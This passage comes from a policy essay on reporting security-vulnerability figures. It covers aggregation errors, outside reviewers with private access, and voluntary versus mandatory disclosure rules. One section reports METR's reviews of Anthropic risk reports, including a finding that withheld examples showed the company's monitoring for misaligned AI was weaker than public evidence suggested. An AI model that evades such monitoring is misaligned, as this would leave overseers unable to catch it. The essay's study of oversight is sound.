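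Encryption also makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose nine companies report 100 flaws each and the tenth types 100,000 instead of 100. The total will be 100,900 instead of 1,000, and nobody will be able to see which figure is wrong. Florêncio and Herley's warning about surveys applies even more here, because a survey's author can look at a suspicious answer. The platform could compute a median as well as a total, or reject figures outside an agreed range. Neither would detect a company that under-reported its flaws by 20%. An auditor would need to see the company's records to detect that.

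### Reviewers with private access

Some AI developers have let outside reviewers see material that they keep from the public. These reviews concern the risk that AI systems themselves cause serious harm, rather than security metrics, but the reporting problem is similar. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

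This case shows that outside readers can be too optimistic even when a company publishes a long report, and that a reviewer with access to the withheld evidence can correct their impression without releasing the examples. A single case is not enough to tell how often withheld evidence is unflattering.

Reviewers with access to private material can still disagree with the company. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on private material, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that a certain risk was very low. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed after Anthropic planned revisions to the report.

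METR also tells readers whether redacted information was important to its conclusions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none was, except where noted. A reviewer of vulnerability figures could make a similar statement after examining rejected candidates, withdrawn ledger entries and unpublished flaws.

Having an outside reviewer examine a company's records reduces the bias from selective publication, but the company still decides what the reviewer may see. A reviewer who hopes for access again next year may also soften their criticism. A contract could help by giving the reviewer the right to choose a random sample and to publish conclusions without the company's approval. The reviewer would still miss any finding that never entered the company's records.

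### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

All these arrangements can be voluntary, and the executive order keeps Gold Eagle voluntary. Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in June that a purely voluntary regime would endanger the banking system and national security. Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

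Supporters of voluntary reporting can point to the candour of aviation reports. Someone who wants to help and has nothing to fear will explain in detail what went wrong, whereas a company that must report may have its lawyers write the shortest account the law allows. Voluntary schemes can also change their questions quickly. In November, while its compulsory rule was still waiting for approval, CISA added questions about attackers' techniques to its incident form, using a standard vocabulary that makes reports easier to compare.

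The main argument for mandatory reporting is that it includes companies that would not volunteer. Companies that do volunteer are rarely typical, and those with the worst records have the most reason to stay out. Amir and colleagues found that withheld cyberattacks were more severe than disclosed ones, which suggests that voluntary disclosure tends to fail where the public most needs it. Mandatory reporting also prevents free riding, in which a company benefits from others' reports while keeping its own findings secret.

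The planned US rule on reporting cyber incidents would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate by one security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). CISA could subpoena information, and organisations would have to keep records of reported incidents for two years. Affected industries have objected to the cost and to the overlap with other reporting duties. Supporters of mandatory reporting could answer that a single well-designed form would replace several overlapping ones, and that small firms could be exempted. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 11 November, more than four years after Congress passed the law.

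A duty to report every vulnerability a company finds would make searching for them more expensive. If each report costs $500 in staff time and legal advice, a company that finds 1,000 flaws pays $500,000, while a company that never looks pays nothing. Some companies would search less, and their products would look safer in the reports while becoming more dangerous. A mandatory list of unpatched flaws would also be an even more attractive target for attackers than Gold Eagle's voluntary one. Mandatory reporting therefore suits events that companies can hardly avoid noticing, such as ransomware attacks, better than flaws they have to search for.

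A narrower duty would avoid much of this. Companies listed in the US may publish profit figures they define themselves, but they must also give the closest standard figure and show how the two relate. A similar rule could apply only to companies that advertise a vulnerability total, requiring them to state how many candidates they found, how many were reviewed and by whom, and how many the maintainers accepted. These figures would not help an attacker if companies gave them for large groups of projects.

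This rule would make publishing more burdensome, so some companies would probably stop, as Verrecchia's model predicts. Little would be lost if the missing totals were mostly ones that looked impressive only without a denominator. The loss would be larger if careful companies also stopped because their lawyers feared an honest mistake, which is a good reason to pair the rule with protection for good-faith errors.
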